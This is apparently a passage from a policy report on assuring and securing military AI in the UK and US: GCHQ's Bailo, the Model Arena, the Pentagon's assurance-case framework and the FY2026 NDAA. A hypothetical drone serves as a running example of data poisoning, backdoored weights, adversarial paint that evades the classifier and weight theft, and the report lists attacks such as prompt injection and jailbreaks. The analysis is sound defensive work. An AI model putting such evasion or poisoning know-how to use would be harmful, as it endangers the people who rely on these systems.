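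The contrast is plausible, but the study used only 15 interviews across three sectors, and some of the praise came from government participants. Outsiders also cannot easily check agencies that work in secret. The study is better evidence of how officials see the differences than of how many faulty systems each sector catches.

Karner and colleagues compare five approaches, which the table summarises.

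| Approach | Example | Main benefits | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public testing laboratories | MITRE's AI Assurance Lab | Specialists are ready to test quickly | Queues, and risks that appear only when a model joins a larger system |
| In-house assurance | The intelligence agencies' core processes | Fits the organisation and builds its expertise | Expensive to set up, and knowledge may stay in one place |
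| Outside assurers | Accuracy and bias tests of police facial recognition | Available at once, with industry paying to train staff | No certification to show who is reliable, and government doesn't gain the skills |
| A mixture | Government sets thresholds, industry tests against them and government validates the result | Keeps competition and helps bodies that lack skills | Officials may not trust the outsiders |
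| Competitions | The Model Arena | Identifies the best models | Difficult to test AI built into a vehicle or weapon |

The drawbacks in the study's table mostly concern quality and cost. Elsewhere, the study cites the possibility that an outside assurer might leak secrets as a reason officials hesitate to hire one.

### Bailo

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, developed a model repository called Bailo and published its code for others to use. GCHQ's *What is Bailo?* lists aims that include encouraging people to reuse models, enforcing consistent reviews and helping to monitor models in service. Each model's card goes through a technical review and a policy review.

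If the drone's developers retrained its model on pictures of snow, they would create a new release and leave the old version unchanged. According to GCHQ's *What is a Release?*, a technical reviewer and a senior responsible officer must both approve the new release. GCHQ's *What's an access request?* explains that anyone who wants to use the model makes an access request, which the senior responsible officer alone decides. The same system records who judged the model and who may use it, and the record of who may use it would help in investigating a theft.

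Neither reviewer is there specifically for security, but Bailo includes some automatic security checks. GCHQ's *Scanning Files* describes two default scanners, which run on uploaded files if administrators have set them up. ClamAV looks for ordinary malware, and ModelScan looks for serialisation attacks, in which someone hides code in a model file so that it runs when a computer loads the file.

These scanners would not find the drone's backdoor, which is in the learned weights and involves no hidden program. The model could pass both scans, score well on the test pictures and get approval from both reviewers. The model's owner also chooses the reviewers, which is another weakness. An organisation could correct this by setting its own rules on who can review a model, and could require one reviewer to ask for a search of the weights.

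### The Model Arena

The Model Arena is for choosing between suppliers, whereas Bailo manages models that an organisation already has. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* (2025) describes the arena as a platform that can assess up to 100 models at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security. The centre developed it with Advai, a British AI assurance company, and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, after the Royal Navy tested several suppliers' models side by side.

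In *The AI Model Arena*, an article on Advai's website, Fawcett (2025) explains that suppliers submit trained models through a common interface. Every model then takes the same tests, and the results appear on live leaderboards. Reliability means consistent behaviour in normal conditions, robustness means consistent behaviour in unusual ones, and security means consistent behaviour under attack, which leaves out theft. A drone that always labels armoured vehicles as lorries is consistent, so its error has to show up in the separate performance score.

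Identical tests make the competition fair, but fixed attacks are weaker than the adapted ones that Nasr and colleagues used. The arena could let attackers adapt and still be fair if every model faced the same kind of attacker with the same number of attempts. Neither description of the arena makes clear whether it does this.

The Defence AI Centre wants suppliers to use their test results to improve their models, which should produce better drones. But a supplier that learns enough about the test can improve its score without improving the drone much, so evaluators would need to keep back some pictures and attacks for a final test.

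The centre says that more comprehensive testing will follow before anyone deploys a model, but it also says in the same announcement that the arena will "ultimately deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques". The first claim is easier to defend, because the arena tests a model rather than a complete drone with its camera, radio and operator.

A recent Ministry of Defence competition closely resembles the drone example. In September 2026, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* invited suppliers to enter models that detect military objects, for use in swarms of autonomous drones over land. The sponsor is the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which the ministry announced in June 2026 with £100 million to speed up the military's use of AI.

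To limit how many companies see sensitive material, the ministry reveals more at each stage of the competition. Stage 1 was due to run from 16 September to 11 October. Suppliers who reached stage 2, planned for the second half of October, would work closely with military users and receive "increasingly representative data". Stage 3 should begin in early 2027. Because the ministry eliminates some suppliers using the least realistic data, it might reject a model that did badly on the first pictures but would have been the best over the real patrol route.

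The tender notice emphasises "strong model performance" and doesn't mention attacks. The arena's security tests may still apply, but a supplier who read only the notice would have little reason to prepare for attacks such as painted vehicles.

### Contracts that last as long as the drone

The ministry is also trying to buy faster. According to CSIS, a procurement route introduced in April 2026 is meant to let it buy software and AI within three months, while contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years. CSIS makes six recommendations to help checks keep up. Three would strengthen the ministry as a buyer by training procurement staff, creating a shared vocabulary for comparing systems and making the Model Arena permanent. The other three concern contracts and the assurance market.

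The ministry's standard conditions on intellectual property were written for patents, designs and technical documents. CSIS wants new clauses on training data, model weights and test data, and wants suppliers to disclose which outside models and components they use and the countries where the computing takes place. The drone's supplier would then have to disclose the third company's vision model.

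CSIS also proposes that a neutral third party hold the weights and training data in escrow, so that the ministry could recover them if the supplier failed or refused to cooperate. This would help the army keep the drone working, but it would create another copy for an enemy to steal. The escrow holder would need protection at least as strong as the supplier's.

A similar problem affects updates. CSIS recommends an accelerated check for routine changes, such as retraining on fresh data from the same kind of operation, and a full check for major ones, such as a new design or environment. This works for ordinary changes in the landscape, but an enemy who knows that the army retrains the drone on pictures from its patrols can park marked vehicles along the route to poison the next version. The update would look routine because neither the location nor the design had changed. The criteria for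 an accelerated check should therefore include who could have influenced the new data.

Contracts would also fund monitoring and specify in advance which events trigger a decision on retraining. CSIS would give routine decisions to the Responsible AI Senior Officers. This would involve them more closely with individual systems than in their first year, when the ministry said they were not responsible for system-level assurance.

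### When the assurer is also a risk

The sixth recommendation is to build a market of outside assurers for defence. The strongest reason is a lack of skills within defence. Several people Karner and colleagues interviewed called outside help "critical" because defence could not do all the work itself. Defence can draw on an existing civilian market, which has more than 524 companies according to the government's 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, though not all of them could test a military drone.

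Independence is another reason. Officials complained that suppliers were vouching for their own products. Powell and Oswald's interviewees raised the same objection to assessors inside government, who may be under pressure to approve a project their colleagues want. An outside assurer avoids both problems only if neither the supplier nor the project team can penalise it for unfavourable findings. CSIS proposes that the ministry buy assurance under a separate contract from the system. This would help, but an assurer that wants the next contract would still have a reason to report favourably.

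The argument against using an assurer is that a good one knows how to defeat the drone. To test it properly, the assurer may need the model's weights, realistic pictures of patrol routes and a record of every paint pattern that fooled the model. A thief who broke into the assurer's server might get instructions for fooling the model as well as the model itself, which is all they would get from the supplier's server. If the assurer tested several suppliers' models, a single theft could expose them all. A dishonest employee could also alter the test results.

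Officials worried about where outside companies would host government data, and one said that a process entirely "outside of Crown control" would not be trustworthy. The usual safeguards are security clearances for staff and List X status for companies, which allows them to hold classified material on their own premises. Both reduce the number of available assurers, and both also need to apply to subcontractors. For example, when the police asked the National Physical Laboratory to test facial recognition, the laboratory hired a private company for the work.

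Neither argument justifies using only insiders or only outsiders. If a ministry lacks the skills to attack its own drone, keeping outsiders away doesn't make the drone safer, because an enemy will look for its weaknesses anyway. An outside assurer could test the model on the ministry's computers and leave both the model and the results there, much as the intelligence agencies use outside tools for specialised tests but keep the wider process in-house. QinetiQ, a defence company, already tests equipment at 16 of the ministry's sites.

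The ministry would still need staff who could understand the results. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), from the technology trade association techUK, warns that a country does not have sovereignty over its AI if it depends on vendors to explain how that AI fails. The same is true if the country depends on an assurer whose report no official can question.

CSIS proposes that the Defence AI Centre publish the minimum assurance required at each of the ministry's five risk levels. This would partly answer the complaint that the ministry's directive never specifies how much evidence is enough, particularly if each level specified the attacker as well as the error rate. Assurers would qualify through a planned civilian certificate with extra requirements for defence. CSIS cites Cyber Essentials as a precedent because the ministry already requires it for some contracts,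 but that certificate does not show that a company's staff can break a model. The defence requirements would have to test whether an assurer can find weaknesses, such as paint that fools a drone, and keep them secret from the enemy.

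## The Pentagon AI office's single assurance case

The British schemes record evidence about attacks separately from evidence about performance, for example under the security heading on Powell and Oswald's system card, and someone then has to relate the two. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* proposes that American military programmes combine both kinds of evidence in one assurance case from the start. Ariel Kapusta of MITRE wrote it with five officials from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) and a researcher at Johns Hopkins University. CDAO leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI. The proposal is meant to speed up that adoption as well as to catch faults.

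### A fixed claim at the top

Kapusta and colleagues define assurance as grounds for sufficient confidence that an AI system, within its defined scope, will achieve what its users intend without unacceptable risks, for as long as it exists. This resembles the international standard's "justified confidence in a claim", except that developers can't choose the claim. Every system's case has the same top-level claim, that the system meets this definition. The drone's developers therefore can't limit their case to the accuracy of its labels. They can still define the scope to exclude fog, but it is harder to exclude painted vehicles, because an enemy can paint vehicles in any weather.

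The word "sufficient" makes assurance depend partly on the audience. A system counts as "assured" when the relevant stakeholders, such as testers, operators and commanders, have enough confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it. The drone could therefore count as "assured" on less evidence with an easily satisfied commander than with a sceptical one.

The assurance case covers security because of how it defines risk. Kapusta and colleagues took their terms from the Pentagon's system safety standard, but replaced its list of harms with a broader definition that includes damage to society and to the mission. A mishap is any event that results in harm, whether or not someone caused it deliberately. Adversaries are therefore one external cause of risk, and the team should consider them in the same risk assessment as a worn-out sensor. Theft of the model is also a risk,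 because an enemy could use a copy to harm the mission.

The framework defines risk as a combination of a mishap's severity and its probability, but the drone's team cannot measure how likely an enemy is to use paint. It would be more honest for the team to write that if the enemy paints its vehicles, the drone will miss about 90% of them. The commander could then judge how likely the enemy is to do so.

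### From plan to patrol

The process has three phases, which the table applies to the drone.

| Phase | Main steps | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Start an assurance plan; describe the need, the system, its scope and foreseeable misuse; identify the AI parts; divide the top-level claim into sub-claims; decide what evidence they need, who will review it and how to maintain assurance later | The army describes its patrols, the developers list the sources of the training pictures, and both agree how many trials and attacks to run |
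| Establish | Plan and conduct assessments; analyse the results; make improvements and check that they work; obtain review and then acceptance of the case | Testers count wrong labels and attack the drone, and the developers fix what they can |
| Maintain | Monitor the system; collect reports from users; control changes; reassess regularly and after major changes; deal with incidents and new risks | The army compares labels with what its patrols find, and repeats the tests if the developers retrain the model |

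Teams can move back and forth between the phases. An "assessment" can be a test, an audit, an inspection, a simulation or almost any other systematic investigation, so a hazard analysis and an attempt to break into the ground station both count. Teams file a cybersecurity test report as evidence for a claim, alongside records of where the data came from.

Kapusta and colleagues want teams to keep the Pentagon's existing safety, cybersecurity and testing processes and reuse their results. Teams would add new documents, such as an assessment of how the model responds to deceptive inputs, where the old processes miss something about AI. After the drone is accepted into service, it remains assured only while it operates within its scope, stays effective and poses acceptable risks.

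### An assurance case for the drone

Suppose the army wants the drone to watch the roads ahead of its patrols on clear summer days. The top-level claim is that the drone will warn patrols about armoured vehicles without unacceptable risk, for as long as the army uses it. The team might divide this into four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Who usually collects it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: the drone mislabels at most 1 armoured vehicle in 1,000 | No errors in 3,000 independent trials with armoured vehicles | Test and evaluation staff |
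| Safety: if the drone mislabels an armoured vehicle, it warns the operator to check the picture | A hazard analysis, and warnings for 198 of 200 wrong labels | Safety engineers |
| Security: nobody has tampered with the model or its data, or copied the weights | Provenance records, matching hashes, server logs and a report on attempts to break in | Cybersecurity staff |
| Upkeep: the army will notice if the drone gets worse, and will stop relying on it | A plan for monthly checks against patrol reports, and a trial showing that the checks detect a weakened model | The unit that flies the drone |

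The accuracy trials have to use armoured vehicles. If only 1% of the vehicles in the area are armoured, 3,000 vehicles chosen at random would include about 30, far too few to support the claim.

The safety sub-claim relies on the model's confidence score, a number that the model produces with each label. Whenever the score is below 80%, the ground station tells the operator to look at the picture. Since the drone made no errors within its scope, the engineers flew it in fog and snow until they had collected 200 wrong labels. The score was below 80% for 198 of them, so about 1% of errors came without a warning. If errors within the scope behave similarly, the chance that the drone mislabels an armoured vehicle without a warning is at most about

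0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000

Testers playing the enemy then paint 20 armoured vehicles, adjusting the pattern until the model labels them as lorries with a high score. The drone mislabels 18 of the 20 without giving a warning, so the chance of an unchecked error for a vehicle with this paint is about 90%.

This finding defeats the safety sub-claim. The engineers had assumed that the model gives low scores when it is wrong, which was true in fog but not when an enemy designs the picture. All the other evidence is still accurate. The drone passed 3,000 trials, the hashes match and nobody broke into the server. But the top-level claim needs all four sub-claims, so it fails as well.

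The team must now improve the drone and check the improvement. It could ask the operator to examine every vehicle that the drone labels as a lorry or car, but if there are 1,000 a day and each check takes ten seconds, this would take nearly three hours a day. It could retrain the model on painted vehicles, then repeat the accuracy trials, the warning tests and the attack, with new patterns. It could also exclude painted vehicles from the drone's scope. The top-level claim might then be true, but the drone would be of little use against an enemy that could paint its vehicles.

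Kapusta and colleagues' framework sets no pass mark. Each programme decides what levels of performance and risk are acceptable, so the 1 in 1,000 above is only the army's choice in this example. One programme could accept a drone that misses 1 armoured vehicle in 1,000, another could accept one that misses 1 in 20, and both drones would be "assured". The British directive also sets no pass mark, for the same good reason. Still, each programme should set its thresholds in the prepare phase, before it sees any results. Otherwise the team could choose a threshold that its drone already meets.

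### The argument for one case

Kapusta and colleagues argue that separate reviews can each approve a system that is dangerous as a whole. Penetration testers, who try to break into computer systems, may look only for familiar software flaws and not test how a slightly altered picture affects the model. A safety board may confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without realising that a deceptive input could make the robot move dangerously. The drone's penetration testers would find that the server is secure, and its safety board would find that the warning works in fog, but neither would have tested the drone on a painted vehicle.

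The reviewers also have trouble reading each other's reports. Cybersecurity specialists write about threats and exploits, safety engineers write about hazards and mishaps, and lawyers check compliance with directives. Security testers might report that they "evaded the classifier" in 18 of 20 attempts. A safety engineer might not recognise this as evidence against the warning system, particularly if the testers never mention the warning. In a joint case, someone has to state which sub-claim the finding affects.

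Separate reviews also waste time. Developers may have to repeat tests, or write several slightly different reports on the same test for different offices. The proposal would serve both speed and safety, which probably makes programme managers more likely to accept it.

The two-review scenario is an illustration, and the framework doesn't report a real system that passed both reviews and then failed. Some evidence comes from a study by Bowers and Thomas that appears in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). A team examined an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network after the aircraft had gone through the compulsory airworthiness and safety processes. The team mapped how the people, software and aircraft controlled one another, looking for commands that could be dangerous if they came at the wrong time or not at all.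 It found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the flight test procedures. One issue was that it was sometimes unclear how control should pass between the human and the software. The study is good evidence for examining a system as a whole, but it gives less support to merging safety with security because the examples given are not attacks.

### The argument for separate decisions

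A single case could weaken independent review. Kapusta and colleagues do not say who should review it, and they make the system's developers responsible for establishing how stakeholders express their confidence and by what criteria. A developer under pressure to deliver the drone might choose reviewers who are unlikely to object. An outside office could appoint the reviewers instead, but it would need enough staff. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the Pentagon's office for operational testing after large staff cuts in 2025. In *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO reported that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Such an office may be tempted to combine reviews to save labour, but using fewer reviewers would leave fewer people who might notice a mistake.

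Secrecy is a further problem. Under the framework's transparency principle, testers, operators and senior officials should be able to see what data support each claim, but successful paint patterns need to be kept from the enemy. Some patterns might also come from intelligence, and sharing them could reveal a source. The team could put the patterns in a restricted annex and state in the main case only how strong the attacker was and how often the attacks succeeded. Most readers would then have to trust the few who could see the annex, but this is better than publishing the patterns or leaving the attack out.

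The risks also fall on different people. An army commander may reasonably accept that the drone will miss some vehicles, because the alternative is to send a patrol with no drone. But a flaw in the drone's ground station that lets an intruder into the army's network endangers everyone on the network, and most of them gain nothing from the drone. The official responsible for the network should therefore be able to refuse permission to connect it, however useful the drone is to the commander.

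The strongest objection is that one signature can hide a weak part. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in three of the drone's sub-claims but only 60% confident in the safety one. The average is about 86%, which sounds reassuring. But the top-level claim needs all four to be true, and if the doubts are independent, the probability of that is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.60 ≈ 51%

The figure could be anywhere from 45% to 60%, depending on how the doubts are related. A reader who sees only the word "assured" doesn't learn this range or which part is weak. Reviewers can rarely give such exact figures, and the Department of Defense lists the difficulty of calculating overall confidence as a drawback of assurance cases.

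These objections are stronger against a single decision than against a single argument. The safety engineers need to see the painted vehicles no matter who signs the final document. The best arrangement is therefore probably a shared case. The safety board and the cybersecurity official would each sign or refuse to sign their own sub-claims, and the commander would then decide whether to accept the whole case. The framework allows this because existing approvals stay in place, but it doesn't require it.

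### How CDAO arrived at one case

CDAO had described assurance as an argument since its first year. In August 2022, *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (Elliott, 2022) gave the formula "Arguments + Evidence = Justified Confidence". Jon Elliott was then the office's head of test and evaluation, and he later helped to write the 2025 framework. In 2022 he divided assurance into test and evaluation and "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its work on making AI trustworthy and consistent with its ethical principles. Security was one of five qualities to test when fitting AI into a larger system, not a third division of assurance. The other four were functionality, reliability, interoperability and compatibility.

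The office nevertheless had tools for attacking models. One was Armory, a platform from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, for measuring how well models and their defences withstand attacks. Another, Themis, was a test harness, software that feeds the same inputs to different models and records the results. Elliott also argued that the Pentagon did not need to be the fastest at developing AI, but should be "fast enough and better".

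By February 2024 CDAO was writing guides for testers who knew little about AI. The guides were meant to get them to "an ~80-90% solution", according to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities*. The office was also assembling shared model-testing software, initially for classifying images and detecting objects, which is the drone's task. The software included programs that attack a model, simulate realistic changes to images and look for wrong labels in the test data. The office had also learned that AI made it harder to decide "how much test is enough".

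That May, CDAO (2024) announced four guides:

- model testing, which covers a model's data and algorithms, including its resilience
- human systems integration, which covers trust, workload and other matters between people and AI
- systems integration, which includes security
- operational testing, which covers performance in real-world scenarios and the system's ability to survive

A tester assessing painted vehicles might have needed three of these guides, because the paint exploits a weakness in the model, raises a question of security, and is used by an enemy who is part of the operational environment. The 2025 framework helped by showing testers how to apply the three sets of results to one claim. However, Kapusta and colleagues described each step only briefly, and said that programmes would need more detail before they could use the framework. They suggested templates, worked examples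 and a database of common hazards as future work.

### Adversarial testing in the 2025 guidebook

Some of that detail came from another office, the Pentagon's office for developmental testing, which covers systems that engineers are still building. In September 2025 it published the guidebook that describes the aircraft study. The guidebook presents assurance cases as one of nearly 30 methods for testing autonomous systems and has a separate entry for adversarial testing.

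Testers simulate an enemy, partly with AI, to find a system's weaknesses, and then analyse how each one would affect the mission. The drone's joint case needs this second step. Security staff would report that the paint worked on 18 of 20 vehicles and also that the operator received no warning, so a patrol might drive into an armoured column. The Department of Defense recommends repeating the tests with varied attacks and changing them as testers learn more about the system. This is closer to how Nasr and colleagues broke published defences than to running a fixed list of attacks. The department also recommends checking layers of defence, which for the drone would mean testing the model, the warning and the operator's check against the same paint.

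The guidebook acknowledges that testers' assumptions about the enemy may be wrong, that the tests need expensive staff and equipment, and that repeated trials can wear out the system. There were also few proven techniques for testing whether an autonomous system can detect and respond to an attack on itself.

The Department of Defense also wants red teams to keep attacking systems after the forces have accepted them, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare. This makes the framework's requirement to reassess systems regularly more concrete. For example, the army could give a red team a few vehicles and some new paint every three months. The guidebook also recommends that programmes document their risk tolerance and the acceptable range of behaviour before deployment, which would give each programme its own standard for passing.

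The guidebook may not apply to the drone's labelling software, though. It covers systems that act independently in the physical world, and excludes both automated tasks in human-operated systems and decision aids that do not physically act. If the drone flies itself, the guidebook covers it. If a pilot flies it remotely and the model only labels vehicles, the software might be excluded, although a wrong label would endanger the patrol just as much. The guidebook is also not a directive and does not assign responsibilities, so a tester could use it to plan an attack on the drone but not to require one.

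### A smaller office and a new harness

Meanwhile CDAO was losing people and rank. Its February 2025 organisation chart (CDAO, 2025) shows assurance under a deputy who was also responsible for acquisition. The acting deputy, Bonnie Evangelista, left soon afterwards, and the news site DefenseScoop reported that the office had not publicly named replacements for several senior officials, including her.

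CDAO reported directly to the deputy defence secretary until 14 August 2025, when the deputy secretary moved it under the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the office's predecessor, said the move signalled to the forces that AI "isn't a priority". But Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that it had allowed the office "to move much more quickly". Both may be right, since an office can deliver AI faster and still have less power to stop a programme that skips its tests.

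The new superior also oversees developmental testing, so the move could have brought the guidebook's testers and CDAO's closer together. But according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy prioritized speed, a different emphasis from Elliott's "fast enough and better".

In March 2026, two organisations outside the AI office asked companies for a standard evaluation harness, a set of tools for testing AI, under the name MYSTIC DEPOT. They were the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office in Silicon Valley, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026) reports that the harness should test any supplier's AI against the government's own criteria, on both unclassified and classified systems. It should also include automated red-teaming,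 simulate failing networks and monitor models continuously. Companies had less than two weeks to respond.

Themis had already applied the idea of a common harness by offering standard ways to connect models from different suppliers, but the new request was broader. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) explains that officials also wanted to know whether people and AI together do better than either alone. This comparison would be valuable for the drone, because its safety sub-claim depends on the operator as well as the model. An evaluator could show painted vehicles to the model, to an operator and to the two together, and find out whether the operator still notices a tank when the model labels it "lorry".

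The request also calls for "gaming resistance" in the benchmarks, so that suppliers can't raise their scores without improving their systems. The strength of the automated attacks is less clear. The solicitation mentions "adversarial prompts and attack patterns", which could mean a fixed list, and prompts are relevant to the language model in the ground station but not to paint. Even with an excellent harness, someone would still have to connect each result to a sub-claim and decide whether the evidence was good enough.

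CDAO officials told GAO that the office's Responsible AI Division was responsible for building trust through rigorous assessment, testing and monitoring. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that, as of February 2026, the office had filled three of its ten authorised responsible AI positions. GAO expected little improvement while the office restructured, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which quotes the audit at length. The council that coordinates responsible AI work across the Pentagon did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage.

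The framework's third phase seems most at risk. GAO surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon about one use of AI each, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten of the Pentagon's 378 cases can't show how common the problem is. But if nobody monitors the drone, its assurance case will still describe the drone as it was on the day of the trials, even after the enemy has changed the paint it uses.

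Programmes may also be able to avoid the earlier phases. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has described barriers in areas including testing and permission to operate on military networks as "operational risks". Delays can indeed lead to deaths if they keep a good drone from a patrol. Hegseth gave a team in the research and engineering office the power to waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The framework is not a statute, so the team could waive a requirement to produce an assurance case. It could not waive a duty imposed by Congress, such as the one in the 2026 defence act to set up a team for assessing AI models.

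## The 2026 US defence act: separate duties for security and assessment

The duty to set up that team is in section 1533 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and members attach policies to it that might not pass on their own. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) reports that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has taken this route.

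Two other sections of the act concern AI security. The Pentagon AI office's 2025 framework had proposed a single assurance case. Congress instead gave the Pentagon three duties, each with its own timetable. The Pentagon must protect its AI, make suppliers protect it, and assess it.

| Deadline | What the Pentagon must do | Section |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the assessment team | 1533 |
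| 16 June 2026 | Develop and implement an AI cybersecurity policy | 1512 |
| 16 June 2026 | Tell Congress how work on the supplier rules is going | 1513 |
| 31 August 2026 | Report to Congress on how well it secures its AI | 1512 |
| 1 January 2027 | Choose lead organisations for different uses of AI | 1533 |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the assessment framework | 1533 |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems | 1533 |
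| None | Finish the supplier rules | 1513 |

### A security policy for the whole department

The US Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the defence secretary 180 days to produce a policy for the cybersecurity "and associated governance" of the department's AI. The policy must deal with threats specific to AI, and Congress named seven of them:

- serialisation attacks (code hidden in a model file)
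- tampering with a model
- data leakage
- prompt injection
- model extraction, in which an attacker copies a model, often by sending it many inputs and studying the answers
- jailbreaks
- attacks through the supply chain

Most of the drone's security problems fit on this list. A contractor who plants a backdoor while labelling the training pictures has attacked the supply chain. A sensible official would treat theft of the weights from a server as extraction or leakage, though it isn't extraction in the narrow sense.

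The list omits evasion attacks, in which an enemy deceives a model without tampering with it or its suppliers, or stealing anything. Painting an armoured vehicle to look like a lorry is one example. The word "including" before the list allows the Pentagon to add other threats, so the policy could cover evasion. But an official who used the list as a checklist could complete it without asking how a drone responds to a disguised vehicle. The list suits language models better than models that interpret camera images, perhaps because most people had language models in mind in 2025.

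The policy must also set standards for "governance, testing, auditing, and monitoring", so Congress included a good deal of assurance in the security policy. This is assurance in much the Orange Book's sense, because the tests are meant to show that systems can resist "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". An auditor might check the server's logs to see who had copied the drone's model weights, and testers might try to get instructions past the filter in the ground station.

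Congress did not define "corruption" in this section. If the word includes fog, as it did for the National Academies committee, the security policy would have to cover the drone's ordinary errors in bad weather. But the rest of the section is about attackers, so the Pentagon will probably read the word more narrowly.

The August report had to assess current security practices and identify gaps. It also had to cover the risks from AI software that staff use without permission, consider commercial tools that protect AI while it runs, and recommend improvements. It did not have to cover whether the department's AI gives correct answers when nobody is attacking it.

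### Security rules for suppliers

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) applies to the drone's supplier. It requires a framework of cyber and physical security standards for AI that the Pentagon acquires. The framework must cover insider threats, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft. The Pentagon must then change its procurement regulations, or take similar action, to make contractors follow the framework.

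Congress wanted security to be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering could do. The Pentagon must prioritise the most capable systems that attackers are likely to want. The strictest rules should provide protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's category for its most sensitive computers.

These two instructions could conflict for the drone. Its model can do only one thing, so it isn't "highly capable" compared with the general-purpose language model in the ground station. But an army facing the drone would value a copy of the drone's model more, because it could use the copy to test camouflage paint. If the Pentagon sorts systems by general ability, the language model might get the strict rules and the drone's model the light ones. Sorting them by what a thief could do with each model would better fit the section's purpose.

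Contractors must protect items including source code, model weights, training methods, development data and "software used for evaluating the trustworthiness" of the system. The last item makes protecting assurance tools, such as a program that counts a drone's errors, part of AI security. An outside company that hosts the testing software under a Pentagon contract would also have to follow the rules, which partly addresses the concern that an assurer's server gives attackers another target.

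Congress mentioned the testing software but not the test images. The section also covers "associated components", which probably include the images. It would be better for the Pentagon to name the images explicitly, because they need as much protection as the software.

The rules also apply only to organisations that have an agreement with the Pentagon, which may leave out the companies that labelled the drone's training pictures and built its underlying vision model. The Pentagon could and should require the supplier to pass the rules on to them, since a poisoned label is just as dangerous when a subcontractor wrote it. Rules for the supplier's server don't protect the weights stored on board the drone if it comes down behind enemy lines. The supplier could encrypt the weights, but the army would have to plan for the loss.

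The section sets no deadline for the framework or the rules, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in its client note *CMMC for AI?* (2026). Congress required only a progress update by 16 June 2026 and a plan in which the Pentagon sets its own milestones.

### A team to assess models

The third duty is nearer to what most of the rival definitions call assurance. Under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who runs CDAO, must lead a team drawn from across the department. The team must write a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon already uses, and guidelines for those it may buy. The framework has to include:

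- standards for performance
- documentation of how developers built each model
- procedures for testing
- compliance with ethical principles
- methods of assessment and periods for validating models
- security and compliance requirements

The last item makes security part of assessment, just as the security policy includes testing. The only security scheme Congress named here is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, which approves cloud services for government use. The army could learn something from that approval about the computers that hold the drone's data, but not whether paint fools the model, so the team would have to add its own requirement.

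Congress listed the team's members by office. They include the department's chief information officer, the technology and acquisition chiefs of the armed services, and the under secretary for research and engineering, whose staff oversee developmental testing. The list doesn't include the director of operational testing, whose office judges whether weapons work in realistic combat, though the defence secretary may add others. The omission is odd because the team has to write testing procedures, and operational testers are supposed to reproduce conditions such as an enemy using paint to fool a system.

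Like the British directive, the section sets no thresholds for passing an assessment. In *The NDAA*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) find this understandable, because thresholds in a statute could soon be out of date and hard to change. They are more critical of Congress for leaving "governance structures" and "ultimate use case-based risk" undefined. The team must set the level of assessment according to that risk, so a drone that warns patrols should get more scrutiny than one that counts lorries in a depot, but the act does not specify how much more.

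Congress did not ask the Pentagon for a list of prohibited and high-risk AI uses, though the Pentagon could have drawn on an earlier one. The Biden administration's framework for national security AI included such a list and was still in force in December 2025, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025).

### Which systems count as major

The Pentagon must use the framework to assess every "major" AI system by 1 January 2028. To count as major, a system must meet three conditions:

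1. It is part of an information system, or materially affects one, that is either "high-impact" under federal information security law or would cause serious harm "if compromised".
2. At least 500 people in the department use it each year.
3. It supports military operations, training or planning, or other work of the department such as human resources.

Systems that the Pentagon uses only for research, development or testing don't count.

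The first condition is a security test based on what would happen if someone compromised the information system, and only systems that meet it get the compulsory assessment of performance and ethics. This makes little difference for the drone, since an intruder in the ground station could do serious harm. But an AI system that often gives bad advice on its own might never qualify for the assessment if it is well isolated and would do little damage if an attacker controlled it.

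The drone could easily fail the second condition. Suppose the army has 40 of them, each with three operators and two analysts. That makes 200 users, so the drone is major only if the 3,000 soldiers on the patrols who receive its warnings also count as users. Congress did not define "user". The law could therefore require an assessment of a program that helps 600 clerks sort personnel files, but not of the drone.

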